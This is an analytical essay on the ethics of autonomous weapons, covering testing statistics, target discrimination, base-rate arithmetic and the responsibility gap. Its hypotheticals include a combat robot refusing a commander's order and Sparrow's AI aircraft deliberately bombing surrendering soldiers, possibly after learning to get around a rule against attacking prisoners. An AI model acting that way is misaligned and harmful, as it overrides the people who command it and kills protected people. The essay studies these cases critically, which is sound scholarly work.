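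How much testing would that take? Suppose that a typical soldier wrongly shoots a civilian in one of every 1,000 encounters where such a mistake is possible. (This figure is invented, since nobody has a real one.) A robot that is exactly as bad as the soldier has a 0.999 chance of getting through one encounter without an error, and a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n independent encounters. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot is better than the soldier, testers need enough error-free trials that a robot no better than the soldier would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck:

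0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The test requires about 3,000 trials if the robot makes no mistakes, about 4,700 if it makes one, and about 6,300 if it makes two. Even a robot that errs only once in 2,000 encounters, half as often as the soldier, has about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

Three thousand trials are easy to run in a simulator but expensive with real vehicles and actors playing civilians. The trials also have to resemble real combat and differ from one another, because testers would learn little about other streets from 3,000 runs of the same street scene. The early stages are the least useful for testing whether a robot confuses civilians with fighters, the most important mistake, because they involve no people. If programmers fix a fault after 2,000 trials, they have changed the robot and, strictly speaking, should start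 again. A robot that keeps learning in service will also gradually become different from the one that passed.

Lin and colleagues raise some of these doubts themselves. In their chapter on open issues, they say it is "difficult if not impossible" to certify a robot as error-free, because a battlefield can differ substantially from a test site and the program may have millions of lines of code. Users routinely find software faults that testers missed. Yet in their chapter on risk, they expect realistic testing to ease most of the main concerns and help resolve the problem of unpredictable behaviour.

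These passages are partly compatible. The authors never ask for a robot without errors, and testers can estimate an error rate without finding every fault. But if combat differs from the tests, the estimate may be badly wrong. Soldiers' training differs from war too, but armies have long experience of how trained soldiers behave in battle and none with a new robot.

The report also suggests using the first combat robots only in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably left, and treating these as a training ground. This would provide data from real combat but little about civilians, and any who had stayed behind would be harmed by the robots' early mistakes.

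### "Eyes on target"

Lin and colleagues write that the laws of war and rules of engagement generally require human "eyes on target", meaning that a person must see what a weapon is about to hit, directly or through a camera and presumably in real time. They cite this as a reason for the general ban on landmines, since nobody sees who steps on one. They seem to overstate the law, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but doesn't specify that someone must be watching it.

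According to the report, the requirement to keep a person in the decision-making loop will almost certainly "seriously degrade battle efficiency soon", and it may also make judgments of risk worse, because a robot on the spot could have better information than an operator thousands of miles away.

The report gives two arguments for relaxing the requirement of human approval. The first is that the Phalanx gun already attacks without it, and that this is acceptable because the gun is a last defence against an incoming missile, perhaps at night. That's reasonable, but it justifies only weapons like the Phalanx, which have seconds to act and don't aim at people.

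The report also argues, more ambitiously, that the eyes on a target need not be human. Engineers write the software that identifies targets, and if tests have shown the software to be accurate enough, it is "arguably a proxy for human eyes". The report adds that demanding perfect accuracy would be unfair, since human soldiers don't achieve it.

The proxy argument could apply to almost any weapon, but it depends on testing that the report itself doubts. It also neglects the value of a second check. When an operator reviews a robot's choice of target, both the operator and the software have to be wrong before the wrong person dies. If the same software selects and confirms the target, one error is enough. The engineers who wrote the software can't provide the second check, because they aren't there to notice, for example, that a truck is full of refugees.

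The report puts the argument tentatively and leaves open how strictly to take the requirement. Participants at a London conference in February 2008, which the report mentions, apparently took a harder line. David Evans, recalling the conference in a comment on the blog post *The artificial morality of the robot warrior*, wrote that the meeting had concluded that merely deploying such a weapon might be a war crime, unless programmers could code the rules of engagement or the army could guarantee that everyone in range was a combatant. He described this as a major shock to the officials who bought weapons.

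### The list of issues

Lin and colleagues list 24 issues, which they sort into six groups.

| Group | Issues |
|---|---|
| Legal | Unclear responsibility; robots that refuse orders; soldiers' consent to risk |
| Just war | Who makes attack decisions; lower barriers to war; imprecise laws and rules of engagement |
| Technical | Telling targets apart; the first-generation problem; robots running amok; unauthorised overrides; competing ethical theories; coordinated attacks |
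| People and robots | Trust within a squad; self-defence; winning hearts and minds; sex robots for troops |
| Society | Enemy counter-tactics; proliferation; a space race; dependence on technology; civil security and privacy |
| Other and future | Ethics research as a cover; robot rights; the precautionary principle |

The questions in the report's list are more useful than its answers. In one hypothetical case, a commander orders a robot to attack a house that shelters insurgents, but the robot refuses because its sensors, which can detect people through walls, show many children inside. The report leaves open whether the army should defer to the robot, which may know more, or to the officer, whose order appears lawful. It notes that letting robots refuse orders might give soldiers more grounds to refuse them too.

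Some of the issues conflict with the advantages that Arkin and the authors claimed for robots. A robot that records misconduct may deter crimes, but it may also weaken the trust that soldiers rely on. A robot that doesn't protect itself can hold its fire near civilians. But robots cost from $100,000 to several million dollars, and an enemy who captures one intact could reprogram it, so an army has good reasons to let it shoot back. The authors expect some compromise, and any compromise would weaken what is probably Arkin's strongest point.

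The list also includes an objection from Sharkey that applies to the Navy report itself. Armed forces might cite ethicists' work to justify going ahead, without doing anything about the risks. Lin and colleagues answer that this would be fairly easy to detect, for example by looking at how much money goes into robot ethics, though perhaps too late for the victims. However, funding is a poor measure, because a defence ministry that wanted a cover would also pay for ethics research, which costs little compared with the robots.

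### Recommendations

The report ends with eight "general and preliminary conclusions". Lin and colleagues keep the better-than-human standard, but they see daunting challenges in meeting even that. They want rigorous testing before deployment. In the long run they favor a hybrid of rules and learning, and until then they want robots to follow the laws of war and rules of engagement instead. They expect accidents to continue, so they ask for more work on who is legally responsible. They also want a balance between secrecy and public disclosure, and cite military robots in space as a subject the public knows very little about.

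The report ranks telling legitimate targets from others among the most urgent problems. While engineers work on it, the report suggests that armies could confine lethal robots to kill boxes, build robots that attack only machines or weapons, give robots no means of self-defence, or start with non-lethal weapons.

The last suggestion is the most cautious, because it would let an army learn from a robot's mistakes with far fewer deaths. But the authors present all of these as options to explore. They don't say who should run the tests, how many a robot must pass, or whether anyone outside the armed forces should see the results. In their conclusions they don't call for a human in the loop, even as a temporary measure, and they had decided earlier that the dangers were not imminent enough to justify delaying research.

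### Reception in 2009

The report became widely known on 16 February 2009 through The Times of London. Times Online's *Military’s Killer Robots Must Learn Warrior Code* (2009) called it the first serious work of its kind and warned of "untold atrocities" unless robots followed a strict code. Other outlets took up the story, including Newser in *Killer Robots Pose Danger to Humans* (2009). In io9's *Robots Must Study To Be Warriors, Claim US Navy*, the writer joked about not knowing whether the report was part of a Terminator game, and wrongly named the Navy's research office as its author.

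Engadget also stated as fact that a software malfunction had made the Army's SWORDS robots aim at friendly targets, an account that Lin and colleagues had described as disputed. They had blamed films such as *Terminator* for irrational fears of robots, and the coverage probably did more to spread those fears than to calm them.

*The artificial morality of the robot warrior* took the report more seriously and summarised it at length, but objected that it doesn't ask whether ethics requires emotion. This is a fair criticism, especially as the report's authors wanted to model a robot's character on virtue ethics. Aristotle thought that a good person has the right feelings as well as doing the right things, so it is hard to see how an emotionless robot could be virtuous.

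Ethicists were interested too. Cal Poly (2009) announced that Lin would give the first presentation on a war-robots panel at that year's meeting of the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics. In August, Palmer (2009) reported for the BBC, in *Call for debate on killer robots*, that Sharkey said American forces had for the first time mentioned resolving ethical concerns in their plans. Lin and colleagues had complained that the 2007 roadmap did not mention this. Their report may have contributed to this change, as may Arkin's project for the Army and Sharkey's own warnings.

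## Whether a robot could tell fighters from civilians

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Sharkey doubted that engineers would soon, or perhaps ever, build a robot that could tell legitimate targets from everyone else. In articles published between 2007 and 2012, he argued that sensors can't recognise people and weapons well enough, that nobody has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and that it takes human understanding to judge what a person intends or how many civilian deaths an attack is worth.

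Better technology could refute the claim about sensors, but a better camera would not settle the claim about judgment, which is partly legal and moral. The claim about definitions falls somewhere between the two.

### Sensors

A robot of the period could carry cameras, infrared and temperature sensors, sonar and lasers. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, acknowledged that these might detect a human being, but not reveal much else. Laboratory programs could recognise faces or read expressions, but they didn't work on real people in motion, and British teenagers hid their faces from surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

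In Sharkey's best-known example, a little girl points her ice cream at a robot to offer it some, and the robot takes the cone for a weapon and kills her. Lin and colleagues trace the example to a 2007 article, and it reappears in Sharkey's *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008) and in his 2012 chapter. The robot fails to recognise an ice cream, and it also fails to understand that a small child holding something out to a stranger is probably being friendly. A robot that recognised the ice cream would spare this girl, but it might still shoot one who held out a real pistol she had found.

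Sharkey thought that if all enemy fighters wore clearly marked uniforms, or better still radio tags, robots might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombardment. But he expected armies to want robots mainly for fighting insurgents, who dress like everyone else. Vehicles can also be hard to tell apart. *The Economist* had illustrated Arkin's work with a Predator that holds its fire until a car full of terrorists has finished overtaking a school bus. Sharkey asked how the aircraft would tell a bus full of schoolchildren from a bus full of guards. In 2008 the US Air Force asked for proposals for small guided munitions that could "reacquire" a target. Sharkey worried that if a targeted truck overtook a school bus, the munition might go after the bus.

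Some soldiers agreed with him. He quotes Major Daniel Davis, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, who in 2007 called it "delusional" to expect algorithms to be fit for life-and-death decisions within about twelve years.

### The definition of a civilian

The instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" is easy to program, but Sharkey pointed out that it is useless unless the computer also has a precise definition of a civilian, and that the laws of war don't supply one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. Under the 1977 Protocol I, a civilian is anyone who doesn't belong to certain listed categories of fighter, and a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

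Sharkey was right that the law gives programmers little guidance, but the bigger obstacle seems to be that the relevant facts are hidden. The law defines civilians as everyone who is not a fighter, and that definition would be enough for a computer that could identify every fighter. But the categories of fighter mostly depend on belonging to an armed force or group, which a camera can't detect. For example, a soldier is still a fighter when asleep in a T-shirt, and a farmer who carries a rifle against thieves is a civilian. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop, and lawyers dispute what counts as taking part.

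A robot that sorted fighters from civilians without error would still commit war crimes if it couldn't recognise fighters who were wounded or had surrendered.

### Intent and proportionality

Sharkey argued that in a war against insurgents, a soldier has to work out what other people intend to do, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. He gave two cases in which a person would know not to shoot: insurgents burying their dead, and children forced to carry empty rifles. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave a similar example, in which a soldier must tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding the person's intentions.

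Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it does the least harm to bystanders. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If an attack near a school would kill all 200 children inside, the software might find a different bomb that would kill only 50. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, given that 50 children will die. Arkin's software worked on the easy problem and relied on a table that people had filled in for the hard one.

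Sharkey listed some of what a real calculation would need. Somebody would have to put a value on killing an insurgent, compare it with the value of a child's life, and predict how the war would go without the attack. They would also have to estimate the chance that the target was there, which depends on the reliability of the informant and of everyone who passed the message on. In 2002 the CIA operators of a Predator mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and fired, killing three people later said to be local men collecting scrap metal. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put names on an American assassination list to erase gambling debts or settle family quarrels.

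These cases show how bad the information can be, but in all of them people made the mistakes or told the lies. Sharkey also accepts that commanders have no objective measure of proportionality and have to judge it subjectively almost every day. He argues that when no calculation gives the answer, the decision should belong to someone who has experience of war and can be held to account. This argument doesn't depend on people calculating better than robots, so it would be a reason to keep a person in charge even if robots became very good at estimating casualties.

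### What 95 per cent accuracy would mean

Even a machine that is usually right about people can be wrong about most of the people it picks out. The following figures are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that 1 adult in 100 in a town is a fighter, and that a robot is right 95 per cent of the time about fighters and 95 per cent of the time about civilians. The share of the people it flags who really are fighters is

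(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 16 per cent.

In a town of 10,000 adults, the robot flags 95 of the 100 fighters and 495 of the 9,900 civilians. About five out of six people it flags are civilians. That proportion depends heavily on how common fighters are, as the table shows for the same robot and number of adults.

| Fighters among the adults | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
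|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

A robot that fired at everyone it flagged in the first town would break the rule that anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Programming the laws of war into the robot wouldn't by itself prevent this, because software such as Arkin's ethical governor would receive the label "combatant" for all 590 people. For 95 per cent of the flagged people to be fighters, the robot could wrongly flag only about five of the 9,900 civilians, or one in 2,000.

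A second check helps a good deal if it is independent. If another observer with the same accuracy looked at the 590 people and judged about 90 of the fighters and 25 of the civilians to be fighters, 78 per cent of the people picked out by both observers would be fighters. But if both observers look at the same blurred picture, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will help less.

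The arithmetic applies to soldiers too, but a soldier on patrol knows that most people in the town are civilians and doesn't assess each passer-by from scratch. A robot can do the same if its designers give it a realistic estimate of how rare fighters are. It would then need much stronger evidence before it classified anyone as a fighter, and it would miss more of the real ones.

### The reply that humans err too

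Lin and colleagues answered Sharkey that a robot need only do better than human soldiers, who also mistake civilians for fighters. They imagined a robot entering a building known to harbour terrorists as a girl chasing a ball runs towards the robot. A frightened soldier might shoot her. They thought a robot might be less likely to, because it wouldn't be afraid.

This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but the example assumes that the robot knows it is looking at a girl. Calmness makes it easier to wait, which may give the robot a better view, but it doesn't improve a program that mistakes children for attackers. In 2008 nobody had the test results to show whether robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Sharkey said in 2012 that no evidence or research suggested machines could match soldiers at this.

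He also wrote that a machine can go wrong "in a way that no human ever would". A soldier who shoots a running child in a dark building makes a mistake that other soldiers can imagine making, so an army can train people to avoid it. But hardly any soldier would shoot a child for holding an ice cream. If a robot's mistakes are strange, its commander will find it harder to predict where they will happen, even if there are fewer of them. Identical robots would also tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, and an enemy who discovered the mistake could provoke it.

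### Canning's proposal to target weapons

John Canning, a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Virginia, hoped to avoid the problem by having robots aim only at weapons. Canning (2009) recalled in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that in September 2003 the centre invited lawyers from the Navy and the Pentagon to discuss machines that could decide for themselves when to fire. According to the chapter he wrote with Dabringer, the Navy's lawyers would insist on a human in the loop for any machine designed to target people, but a machine that targeted the "bow" or the "arrow" and not the "archer" might be allowed to fire by itself.

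Canning's 2006 slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, proposed the rule that machines should target machines, and men should target men. The robot would find and destroy weapons without asking permission. If a commander wanted to kill a particular person, a human operator would take over the controls. Canning's motives were financial as well as ethical. He thought armies could not afford large numbers of armed robots if each one needed its own operator.

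Canning found several precedents, including the Phalanx gun and CAPTOR, an American sea mine in service from 1979 to 2000, which ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. He also noted that anti-tank mines are much less controversial than mines meant for people.

For hand-held weapons, Canning proposed that the robot first warn the enemy that it was about to destroy the weapon. It might then use a non-lethal device to drive the person away from the weapon. In the chapter with Dabringer, he describes a "dream machine" that walks up to an enemy fighter, takes the rifle, saws it in half with a diamond-tipped saw, hands back the pieces and says "Have a nice day!" Against a tank or a ship, the robot might only need to make a hole in the gun barrel or disable the steering.

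Sharkey objected that in most circumstances a robot can't pinpoint a weapon without also pinpointing the person using it, and that it can't reliably tell weapons from other things. He used the ice cream example against this proposal in particular. He also asked what would happen if the enemy put weapons on the roof of a school or hospital. Canning had foreseen such tricks and wanted robots to record what their sensors detected so that the army could prove the enemy's guilt, but a recording wouldn't protect the people in the building.

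A robot that targeted only weapons would also need to know, for legal reasons, who was holding them. *Robot Rules of War* (2007), an article on Military.com, explains the proposal with the example of an insurgent carrying an AK-47: the robot may destroy the rifle, and if the insurgent dies, that is "collateral damage". But an Air Force lawyer whom Canning quotes says that in many situations the law lets soldiers target the gun, the person holding it, or both. If the person is a lawful target, the robot doesn't need the collateral damage argument. If the person is a civilian, such as the farmer guarding against thieves, the argument doesn't work, because the rule of proportionality applies and the military gain is one rifle.

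Canning's slides also make an exception that could undo much of the rule. Under it, when someone shoots at the robot, hostile intent is "already established" and the robot may "kill the source". Canning may have meant only the weapon, but a robot that quickly returns rifle fire is unlikely to hit the rifle without also hitting the person holding it.

Lin and colleagues thought that the proposal would postpone the problem of discrimination if Sharkey was right, but would still give people an extra layer of protection. That seems about right. The proposal works well for missiles, submarines and tanks, which are large and distinctive and which civilians don't carry, but badly for small arms, which matter most in a war against insurgents.

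### Zones that civilians have left

Another way to avoid the problem, proposed by Lin and colleagues, was to confine robots to kill boxes, where few civilians should remain. They also suggested guarded perimeters, provided that everyone knows the army will treat trespassers as enemies and that there are safeguards to keep out wandering children. They compared the remaining risk to that of using guard dogs.

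The table shows why this could help. If half the people in a zone are fighters, 95 per cent of those the robot flags are fighters, even though the robot is no better at telling fighters from civilians. But each civilian who remains still has about a one in 20 chance of being flagged. Those who remain are likely to include old and sick people and the relatives looking after them, and they don't lose their legal protection by staying.

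Restricted zones also don't protect fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender, who are probably most common in areas of heavy fighting. And an army can't easily use such a zone against insurgents who live among civilians and can leave with them.

Sharkey agreed that lawyers could treat a robot in a kill box much like a bombing mission. He meant this partly as a warning, since he thought a government that wanted autonomous weapons could find a legal argument for them. The comparison is still useful, because in a bombing mission a person chooses the area and has to check who is in it. With a kill box, the commander does this part of discrimination and has to keep checking, because civilians may come back for food or belongings.

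### Which claims have aged

The claim about sensors has held up least well. In 2009 Sharkey expected that for the next 25 years robots would discriminate between targets no better than the heat-seeking BLU-108. In 2012 he accepted that machines might achieve limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. By 2026 general-purpose AI models could describe an ordinary photograph in detail, and would rarely confuse an ice cream with a gun in a clear, close-up picture. Police forces also use face recognition on moving crowds.

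Recognising targets is harder on a battlefield than in photographs because the robot may be far away, its view may be obscured by smoke or darkness, and people will try to hide what they are carrying. Armed forces publish little about how accurately their systems recognise targets, so much of the public evidence comes from civilian products. Even if a system recognised vehicles accurately, that would not show that it could tell fighters from civilians. A useful test would measure how often the system mistook civilians for fighters, and would record the distance, the weather and whether anyone was trying to fool it.

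Modern systems learn from labelled examples, and they can recognise dogs although nobody has defined a dog in code. Sharkey's claim about definitions assumed that a programmer must write down what a civilian is, so it needs restating in terms of labels. Somebody has to label the examples, which is easy for a soldier in uniform. But the right label for an insurgent in ordinary clothes depends on facts outside the picture, so people have to guess, and a system trained on their guesses will reproduce them.

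Researchers have done some work on recognising injury. In 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Triage Challenge, in which teams use drones and ground robots to find simulated casualties and assess their wounds. The aim is to help medics, and detecting that an enemy soldier is bleeding does not establish that the soldier is out of the fight. There seems to be no comparable public test for recognising surrender or civilian status. Software can detect raised hands, but people also surrender by waving a cloth or climbing out of a vehicle, and some people fake surrender. A test with actors would measure only how well a machine recognises acted behaviour.

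Sharkey also suspected that human-level discrimination, with adequate common sense, might be computationally intractable, though he admitted that some unforeseen event could change his mind. That suspicion looks weaker now that AI models can explain why a child might hold out an ice cream to a stranger. This ability doesn't show that they would judge people's intentions reliably in combat, and even a correct judgment wouldn't settle what the law allows. If a machine correctly identifies a man with a rifle walking towards a checkpoint, whether anyone may shoot him still depends on his status, what he is doing and the rules of engagement.

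The British organisation Article 36 works on this gap between recognising something and being entitled to attack it. *Target profiles* (2020) covers the patterns of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. In it, Article 36 asks how a commander can keep enough control over such a weapon without knowing exactly where and when it will use force, and concludes that existing law gives no straightforward answer. More accurate sensors would help the weapon detect what fits its profile, but people would still have to decide whether everything that fits is a lawful target.

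The claim about proportionality has held up best. A current AI model will give a number if asked how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, but nobody could test whether the number was right, because there is still no agreed measure.

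## Who is responsible when a robot commits a war crime

Sharkey wanted people to make the hard judgments about civilian deaths partly because people can be held responsible for them. It is much less clear who is responsible for a robot's judgment. Andreas Matthias, of the computing centre at the University of Kassel in Germany, described this problem in 2004, using examples mostly unrelated to war.

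### Machines that learn in use

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To control something, they have to know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to the operator by providing a manual that describes how the machine will behave. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down their own house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

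Machines that learn in use have no reliable manual. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose later routes. If it drives into a hole, the operator can point out that nobody told it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. In a third, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

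Matthias thought that better engineering would not eliminate errors by machines that learn. A machine that learns by trial and error while it works has to try things that may go wrong. If it uses a neural network, it stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, so nobody can find and correct a mistaken lesson as they could a written rule. He used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

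One of Matthias's examples suggests that many of these responsibility gaps are harmless. A technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle by remote control may lose it in a sandstorm, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for this loss and that society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. Society could also cover the cost of the executive's missed meeting. The gap is alarming only where compensation is not enough, as with a war crime. Matthias mentions military missiles only in a list of machines that act out of their makers' sight.

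He also thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he called for new moral and legal rules to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow, by contrast, argued that autonomous weapons should not be used in war.

### The bombing of the surrendering soldiers

Sparrow seems to have reached the problem independently, since he does not cite Matthias and had looked up many of his own sources in 2002. In *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, an interview with Dabringer, Sparrow (2010) gave two reasons for writing the paper. He was interested in how moral responsibility relates to having a body, and he feared that military robots would blur responsibility for killing until nobody answered for particular deaths.

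In the central case of Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007), an aircraft flown by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, misread the scene or received confusing orders. It attacks for a reason, perhaps to save the resources needed to guard prisoners, to frighten other enemy troops, or to avenge robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

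Sparrow argues roughly as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers cannot fairly answer for what it does.
3. The officer who sends it into battle cannot fairly answer for it either.
4. Nor can the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow acknowledges that an army could simply decide to blame the commanding officer. He concludes that autonomous weapons are unfair either to the dead, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to an officer who takes the blame for something outside their control.

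Sparrow said in the interview that his argument applies only when one could plausibly say that the robot itself decided to kill. It does not cover remotely operated weapons such as the Predator, because the distant operator who fires the missile is the killer.

### A responsible person for each death

Sparrow's first premise rests mainly on respect for the enemy. He says an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues on practical grounds that rules such as discrimination have to apply to someone, and that if nobody could identify war criminals, courts could not prosecute them and wars would become much worse.

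He accepts, however, that accidents happen, especially in war, and that sometimes nobody is to blame for a death. But he condemns any weapon whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties.

This allowance makes the premise more believable, but it also makes the rest of the argument harder to defend. Suppose an officer sends the aircraft on a hundred missions against armoured columns and it attacks them lawfully, but on the next mission it bombs the surrendering soldiers. The aircraft carried out the first hundred attacks as the officer ordered, so only the last attack leaves a gap in responsibility, and that attack is not typical of the aircraft's missions.

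Sparrow could reply that the officer isn't responsible for the lawful attacks either, because the machine chose the targets. That seems wrong, because an officer who orders a platoon to take a hill is responsible for the attack even though the soldiers decide whom to shoot.

A better reply is that the bombing was no accident. The aircraft decided to kill prisoners, whereas nobody decides to kill the people hit by a shell that lands short, and perhaps someone must be responsible for every decision to kill. But Sparrow's point about relatives gives this reply little support, because a family whose son was killed by a stray shell may also have nobody to blame.

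Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, later developed the comparison with accidents. If a bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody is at fault for the deaths if building a stronger bridge would have wasted money better spent elsewhere. Similarly, a company that sells an anti-malarial drug knowing that a few patients will hallucinate is responsible for the hallucinations but not necessarily to blame for them. Simpson and Müller think that the main question about armed robots is also whether the risks are fair. This is harder to answer in war, because the people who bear much of the risk are on the other side and usually gain nothing from the robot.

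### Why Sparrow expected human approval to disappear

Sparrow agrees that keeping a human in the loop would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects the rising pace of battle to end this practice, starting with air combat. The radio link to an operator is also a weakness, because hills or bad weather can interrupt it and an enemy can jam it, perhaps disabling a whole robot force at once. Once one country has weapons that work without the link, every other country has a strong reason to develop them too. In 2010 he called this an "arms race to autonomy". He adds that even an operator who approves each attack may depend on software to identify the target.

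This is a plausible forecast of what armies will want, but it fits his central case badly. The decision to bomb soldiers who have laid down their weapons doesn't have to be made within half a second, so an aircraft could ask a person first. If the enemy had jammed its communications link, it could leave the soldiers alone. The pressure to act without human approval is greatest in fights between fast machines, where there are few civilians or prisoners to protect.

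The forecast also shows only that armies will be tempted to drop human approval. If human approval avoids the wrong that Sparrow describes, an army has a moral reason to keep it, even at some military disadvantage.

### The programmers

Sparrow would blame programmers who had been negligent, but he gives two reasons why programmers might not be at fault. They may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever uses it anyway accepts the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

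The comparison with parents is of limited help. We stop blaming parents largely because their grown children have become responsible for themselves. Sparrow thinks a robot never becomes responsible for itself, so nobody takes over responsibility from the programmers.

His own notes also make it harder to believe that the programmers in his case are innocent. He writes that the aircraft's "reasons" might be the result of a calculation based on objectives its programmers gave it, such as preserving friendly forces, attacking enemy morale and collecting information about new munitions. But programmers who tell a bomber to attack enemy morale and forget to exclude prisoners are negligent. They would have a better excuse if they had included a firm rule against attacking prisoners and the aircraft had learned to get around it. Even then, someone would have to explain why the aircraft was able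 to change such a rule.

### The officer who takes the risk

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery, where whoever orders the firing accepts the risk of stray shells. Sparrow thinks this is fair enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that a weapon is autonomous to the extent that an officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. He denies that autonomy is mere unpredictability, because an officer could then trust a more autonomous weapon less, yet "smart" weapons are advertised as more reliable than ordinary ones. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the risk that the officer will be held responsible for decisions the machine made.

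This is less of a puzzle than Sparrow suggests. A robotic weapon can hit the right target more often than artillery does and still, very occasionally, do something nobody expected. An officer who uses it instead of artillery accepts a smaller risk of a mistake, though the mistake may be a stranger one.

The officer may still have something to answer for. People can control whether they take a risk without controlling the result. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park doesn't choose whom it bites, but we still blame them for the bite. Sparrow partly concedes this in another note, where he calls his principle about autonomous agents "an oversimplification", since other people can be responsible for the circumstances in which an agent acts. An officer could therefore be guilty of sending the aircraft somewhere that enemy troops were likely to surrender, without being guilty of deliberately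 killing prisoners.

Under military law, commanders can already be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by human subordinates that they knew or should have known about. *Command Responsibility* (2021) extends this idea to autonomous weapons. Commanders would have to tell their forces what they know about the weapon, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

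Sparrow can still point to a case in which the tests were thorough and the officer's orders were cautious, but the aircraft bombed the prisoners anyway. Calling the officer reckless would be unfair, and there may be nobody else to blame. This leaves a real gap in responsibility, but it is much smaller than the one Sparrow describes and seems to closely resemble the accidents that his first premise permits. He needs a further reason to think that a machine's unforeseeable choice is morally worse than an unforeseeable malfunction.

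### Punishing a machine

Sparrow seriously considers blaming the robot itself. He imagines docking its wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These might satisfy a wish for revenge, but he thinks they would be punishment only if the robot suffered and its suffering mattered to us as a person's does. If we punished a robotic aircraft for a bombing and later found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first one.

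No robot in use or planned came close to this. Sparrow says that if one ever did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to be destroyed would be as serious as sending a soldier to die. That would remove the main reason for building it.

Blame may not depend on the capacity to suffer. Sparrow admits in a note that if punishment aims to reform offenders, they may not have to suffer. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, a later essay in The Gradient, considers whether a robot could be blameworthy without feeling pain. Such a robot would have "machine guilt", an internal state that registers its wrongdoing and leads it to revise its judgments when people criticise it. The essay also describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by the experimenters, wrongly insisted that participants had failed to win a game. Sixty-five per cent of them held Robovie at least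 somewhat accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable.

This shows that people are willing to blame robots, but not that robots deserve blame. An annoyed player may be satisfied with telling Robovie off, but the families of the dead soldiers would probably not be satisfied to hear that the aircraft had registered its error and updated its software. Sparrow seems right that the machine cannot be held responsible, at least for any machine that engineers knew how to build in 2007.

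### The comparison with child soldiers

What Sparrow says about people is in tension with what he says about the machine. He holds that an autonomous agent is morally responsible for its own acts, and that nobody else is, because the agent is the author of those acts. If the robot is not responsible, it seems to follow that it isn't autonomous in this sense, and that responsibility stays with the people who made or used it.

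Sparrow compares autonomous robots to child soldiers. A child makes real decisions, so the adult who gives the orders doesn't fully control what the child does. But young children don't understand the moral weight of killing, so we can't properly hold them responsible or punish them. Sparrow says that when armies of children fought in Angola and Liberia, nobody was in control and civilians died without anyone being responsible. He expects robots to become about as autonomous as children fairly easily, but doubts that they will ever become fully responsible.

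Most people would disagree with him about child soldiers. Simpson and Müller give the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings. They add that it is negligent to give even a permissible task to someone not competent to do it, like letting a learner driver take a car out alone.

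Simpson and Müller accept that there can be responsibility gaps of the kind Sparrow describes. When two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993, nobody was fully responsible for the death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But an army arms its robots and sends them out to kill, which no adult did with those boys, so the child soldier comparison supports blaming the commander.

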